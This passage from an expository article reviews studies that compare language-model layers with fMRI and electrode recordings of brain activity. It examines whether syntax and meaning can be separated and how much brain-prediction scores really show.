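The same reasoning would make the primary auditory cortex, where the cortex begins to process sound, a centre for syntax. Syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, and *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kumar and others in which those layers best predicted activity in that region. It is more likely that the region responds to sound and that something in those layers happens to vary with the sound of the words.

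A model layer rarely holds only syntax or only meaning. DeepSeek-V3 keeps syntactic information in the layers where meaning is clearest, and BERT is similar. In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022), Oota, Gupta and Toneva trained probes on all 12 layers of BERT. Accuracy in predicting the depth of the syntax tree was 76% at the first and last layers and never exceeded 79%. Accuracy in predicting tense stayed between 87% and 89%.

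Even if a late layer did carry mainly meaning, a brain region that it predicts better than an early layer does would not necessarily process meaning. Suppose that a region responds only to a syntactic quantity s, so that its activity is y = 2s. A late layer contains two numbers, x₁ = 5m and x₂ = s, where m is a semantic quantity independent of s and with the same variance. Meaning then accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in this layer. But an encoding model can predict the region perfectly by giving x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 2. If an early layer contains only s + e, where e is unrelated information, it will predict the region less well.

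We can conclude only that the region's activity varies with something that a weighted sum can extract more easily from this layer than from the others. In the review *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) ask for behavioural, temporal and causal evidence before anyone makes a stronger claim about mechanisms. Researchers have to separate syntax from meaning before they fit the encoding model if they want to find out which kind of information the language model and the region share.

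### Averaging out the meaning

In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) separated syntax from meaning by averaging a model's vectors over sentences with the same structure. The DeepSeek-V3 study later obtained its syntactic centroids in a similar way. For each sentence in a set of stories, Caucheteux and colleagues generated ten others by replacing every word with one of the same class and grammatical role. *Not very happy*, for example, could become *dimly so true*. They ran the new sentences through GPT-2 and averaged the vectors from layer 9. A linear model could predict word class and the depth of the syntax tree from these averages, but not how frequent a word was or what kind of thing it referred to.

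The brain data came from 345 people who had listened to 27 stories in an fMRI scanner. If R(X) is the correlation between predicted and actual activity for the full vectors X, and R(S) is the correlation for the syntactic averages S, then

contribution of syntax = R(S) − R(sound features),

contribution of meaning = R(X) − R(S).

The sound features included the number of words and speech sounds per scan. Syntax contributed in the temporal and lower frontal lobes on both sides of the brain. Meaning also contributed across a wide area, most strongly in the cingulate cortex, the supramarginal gyrus and the middle of the frontal lobe. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that syntax and meaning share a distributed network rather than occupying separate modules.

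In these formulas, meaning is whatever remains after syntax is removed, so it includes tone and style, as the researchers acknowledge. Any information that syntax and meaning share counts as syntax. The researchers also averaged the brain activity of everyone who had heard the same story, which could blur two neighbouring areas into one. But Fedorenko and colleagues, who located the areas separately in each person, found no region that preferred syntax either.

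The analysis gave similar results with every layer of GPT-2, although the fit was best around layer 9. So the syntactic parts of early and late layers predict much the same brain areas.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) make this point more directly in *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language*. They used only layer 8 of GPT-2 and varied how much of the story's order the model received. To isolate what a sentence contributes without its context, they put ten different random selections of other sentences before it and averaged the resulting vectors. They did the same for single words and for eight-sentence paragraphs.

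With recordings from 305 people, this one layer was enough to distinguish regions that respond to words from regions that also need sentences or paragraphs. Lerner and others found a similar pattern in 2011 by playing scrambled stories to seven people. A hierarchy in the brain therefore doesn't have to match a hierarchy of layers. However, the brain hierarchy here concerns the amount of context and doesn't separate syntax from meaning.

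### Training on grammar or content words alone

Another approach is to train separate models on syntax and on meaning. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, made two reduced versions of a large collection of novels. One kept only the content words. The other replaced each word or punctuation mark with a code for its word class, its grammatical features and the number of phrases that end there. They trained a four-layer GPT-2 and a GloVe model on each version. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

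The separation worked fairly well. From the vectors of the grammar-only models, classifiers identified syntactic categories with over 95% accuracy but semantic categories with only about 25%, where chance was 16%. From the vectors of the content-word models, they identified semantic categories with over 80% accuracy and syntactic categories with 45%, which is well above chance because content words carry a good deal of grammatical information.

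Both kinds of model predicted activity in many of the same regions in 51 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*, but the voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) they predicted best differed. Pasquiou and colleagues selected the top 10% of voxels for each model and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of voxels in both sets divided by the number in either. For GPT-2, the index was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right. If each set had 100 voxels, they would share about 33 on the left and 75 on the right.

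In the left hemisphere, the voxels best predicted from syntax were mostly along the top of the temporal lobe and in the inferior frontal gyrus. Those best predicted from meaning were mostly at the back of the middle temporal gyrus and in the angular gyrus of the parietal lobe. Pasquiou and colleagues also combined the two sets of vectors in one encoding model to see what each added to the other. Adding syntax improved predictions in only a few areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the upper temporal lobe, while adding meaning improved them throughout the network, including in those areas.

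This is the best evidence from language models for some division of labour, but it shows only a difference of degree. It is compatible with the results of Fedorenko and colleagues, because a region can be among the best predicted by syntax and still respond just as much to meaning. The syntactic codes may also predict brain activity partly because they correlate with sound. Function words such as *the* tend to be short and unstressed, and speakers often pause at the end of a sentence. Pasquiou and colleagues controlled for loudness, word rate and word frequency, but they say such controls can't be perfect.

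Neither reduced model can easily represent who did what to whom. From *Maria thanked her doctor*, the content-word model receives *Maria*, *thanked* and *doctor*, and the researchers altered it to stop it using the absolute positions of words. The grammar-only model receives the sentence's structure but not the people involved. This may be why a GPT-2 trained on the full text predicted activity in most of the brain better than the two reduced versions together, whereas GloVe, which ignores context, showed no such advantage. Pasquiou and colleagues take this as a sign that syntax helps build the meaning of a sentence. They also point out a simpler cause, that removing words like *and*, *or* and *she* removes some meaning as well as grammar.

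### Removing one property at a time

Oota and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed properties, one at a time, from the vectors of an ordinary BERT. The properties were sentence length, two syntactic ones (the depth of the syntax tree and the sequence of the main phrases) and three that they counted as semantic (tense and the grammatical number of the subject and of the object). To remove a property, they fitted a regression that predicts BERT's vectors from the property's labels, and subtracted the prediction from the vectors. They then compared how well the original and altered vectors predicted the brain activity of 18 people listening to a story.

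Removing any of the six properties made BERT's predictions of brain activity worse, while removing a random label made no significant difference. So the information shared by BERT and the brain includes these properties or something correlated with them. BERT kept much of its predictive ability even with all six removed.

They also asked which properties could explain why the middle layers predict the brain best. For each property, they correlated the loss in probe accuracy with the loss in fit with the brain across the 12 layers.

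| Property removed | Whole brain | Inferior frontal gyrus | Posterior cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrases | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Tree depth | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Object number | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Subject number | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Tense | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Sentence length | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that syntax contributes most to the peak in the middle layers, especially in the inferior frontal gyrus. The evidence is thin because each correlation covers only 12 layers, and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. The comparison with meaning is even weaker because Niu and colleagues agreed that the three "semantic" properties it uses are arguably matters of syntax or word form. The experiment therefore shows that grammatical information matters for the fit with the brain, but it can't show that it matters more than meaning.

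Removing one property also affects related ones. When the researchers removed the subject's number, average accuracy on the object's number fell from 94% to 71%. They acknowledge that their method removes anything that correlates with the chosen property in the story, and suggest using larger datasets to address this.

### Scrambled sentences

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the conclusion of Oota and colleagues. Kauf and colleagues used fMRI recordings of ten people reading short passages, with 627 sentences in all. They fitted encoding models to predict responses in the language areas from GPT-2 XL's vectors for the original sentences. Then they gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of held-out sentences and tested how well the new vectors predicted people's responses to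 the originals.

| What GPT-2 XL received | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Seven such swaps | 0.29 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.01 |
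| Random words, same length | 0.03 |

Reversed sentences scored about three quarters as high as the originals, whereas function words did not score reliably higher than random words. Paraphrases scored 0.31, although on average they shared fewer than half their words with the originals. The general pattern held when Kauf and colleagues also fitted the encoding models to altered sentences, so it wasn't just a result of giving the regression unfamiliar input.

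The experiment shows which information in GPT-2's vectors helps to predict the brain's response to intact sentences, the only kind the participants read. It doesn't show how the brain would respond to *pollen produce that plants local conserve*, or what the brain did to understand the original sentence, so it doesn't establish that the brain largely ignores syntax.

Scrambling doesn't remove all the syntax, either. The words *beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen* still make it fairly clear that the plants produce the pollen, and GPT-2 may recover some of the structure just as a reader would. Syntax also made a measurable difference, since every change to word order lowered the score significantly, by 8% to 24%. A single swap lowered it almost as much as a paraphrase did.

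The most important limitation is that any encoding model can explain only differences between brain responses. The passages varied in meaning, covering 48 topics such as clothes and beekeeping. But if every sentence took about the same effort to parse, an encoding model would not detect parsing even in a region that did nothing else. Kauf and colleagues also used one vector and one brain response per sentence, which averages out any extra activity at a difficult word. Pasquiou and colleagues scanned the brain every two seconds and coded the grammar of each word, which may be why syntax predicted more in their study.

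A fairer test would use pairs such as *Maria thanked her doctor* and *Her doctor thanked Maria*, which have the same topic and vocabulary. If GPT-2's vectors could predict how brain responses to the two sentences differ, the prediction would have to be based on structure or on the meaning that depends on it.

### Why middle layers fit best

In most studies, a model's middle layers predict brain activity better than its last ones. If layers progressed from syntax to meaning, this would suggest that the brain's language areas are about halfway between the two. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose a different explanation. In their account, a model builds an abstract, high-dimensional description of the text up to its central layers, then works towards predicting the next word. They suggest that the brain shares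 more with the description than with the prediction, so the layers where the first phase ends predict brain activity best.

To locate that point, they measured each layer's *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which its vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but a point on it can move in only two, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. One can estimate this number from distances. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so the distances to a point's 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours have a typical ratio of

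r(2k) / r(k) ≈ 2^(1/d).

A ratio of 2 means one dimension, 1.41 means two, and 1.07 means about ten.

Cheng and Antonello studied four models, using brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, and the average correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 depending on the model. In OPT-1.3b, a model from Meta, brain predictions were best at layer 17, where predictions of the next word began to improve sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

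*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended this to six language models, three speech models and recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. In the language models, intrinsic dimension correlated with the fit at 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for the electrodes. If prediction is what models and brains share, surprisal should be low where the fit is good, but it correlated at only −0.63 and −0.31. After being trained to predict fMRI responses directly, one speech model had higher intrinsic dimension and more semantic content.

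This account further weakens the argument from layers to regions. A region may match a middle layer better than a late one because the late layer has shifted towards predicting the next word, whatever the region does with syntax or meaning. Intrinsic dimension also measures how much the vectors vary, but not what varies, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the peak as "meaning abstraction", but they also cite research in which models begin at the peak to distinguish similar-looking inputs with different syntactic structures. The layers that fit the brain best therefore likely contain a lot of information about both syntax and meaning.

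### How much does a brain score prove?

A "brain score", the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, can be high for uninteresting reasons and can look more impressive than it is. Kauf and colleagues report a score of 0.35 for original sentences, which is above their estimated ceiling of 0.32. They obtained that ceiling by predicting each person's responses from other people's. But a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the recorded responses. A model that reaches the ceiling predicts a person's responses about as well as other people's responses do, but it may still leave much of the region's activity unexplained.

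Simple features such as sentence length and speech rate can account for part of a score, because they affect brain activity and a model's vectors may reflect them. Researchers usually control for this by measuring the gain over a baseline that already contains such features, as Caucheteux and colleagues and Pasquiou and colleagues did. In the reading data, length explains little, since random lists of the same length scored 0.03.

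Another problem is how researchers divide the data. Kauf and colleagues held back a fifth of the sentences at a time, so the encoding model was often trained on other sentences from the same passage. It might then predict a response partly from the topic, or because scans taken close together tend to be similar. When each sentence was replaced with another on the same topic, the model still reached almost a third of its original score, though the procedure left about 9% of the sentences unchanged. Holding back whole stretches of a recording reduces this risk. Pasquiou and colleagues tested on a separate scanning run of about ten minutes, and Cheng and colleagues on three entire stories. Both still found predictions above their baselines, so shared topics and neighbouring scans can't explain all of the fit.

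Random word features can also predict some brain activity. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and expanded it into up to 2,048 random features. These features predicted fMRI responses with a correlation of about 0.04, probably because the same word always had the same features. Layers of trained models exceeded 0.1, including some with a lower intrinsic dimension than the random features. Pythia's fit also improved during training. These results show that learning matters, but the random features ignore context. A copy of each model with random weights would be a stricter baseline because it would still mix information from neighbouring words.

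The most serious recent challenge comes from Yang and colleagues. They used brain recordings from 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. BERT models predicted activity in a wide network that was similar across the three languages. But the regions they predicted hardly changed from layer to layer, and BERT's vectors did not consistently predict activity better than vectors that ignore context, although they did add some information. If every layer predicts the same regions, the second premise of the argument relies on a "best" layer that is only slightly better than the others.

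Yang and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension did not follow the fit with the brain across layers, which contradicts the two-phase account. Their data may have been too limited and too coarse to detect small differences between layers. They had about an hour and a half of listening per person and averaged activity within 416 regions, while Cheng and colleagues had about 20 hours per person and roughly 90,000 voxels. But this can't fully explain the result for context, because Pasquiou and colleagues used English recordings from the same collection and found that GPT-2 predicted many regions better than GloVe. Pasquiou and colleagues compared individual voxels and used a left-to-right model, so running both analyses with the same models and voxels would show whether the methods caused the disagreement.
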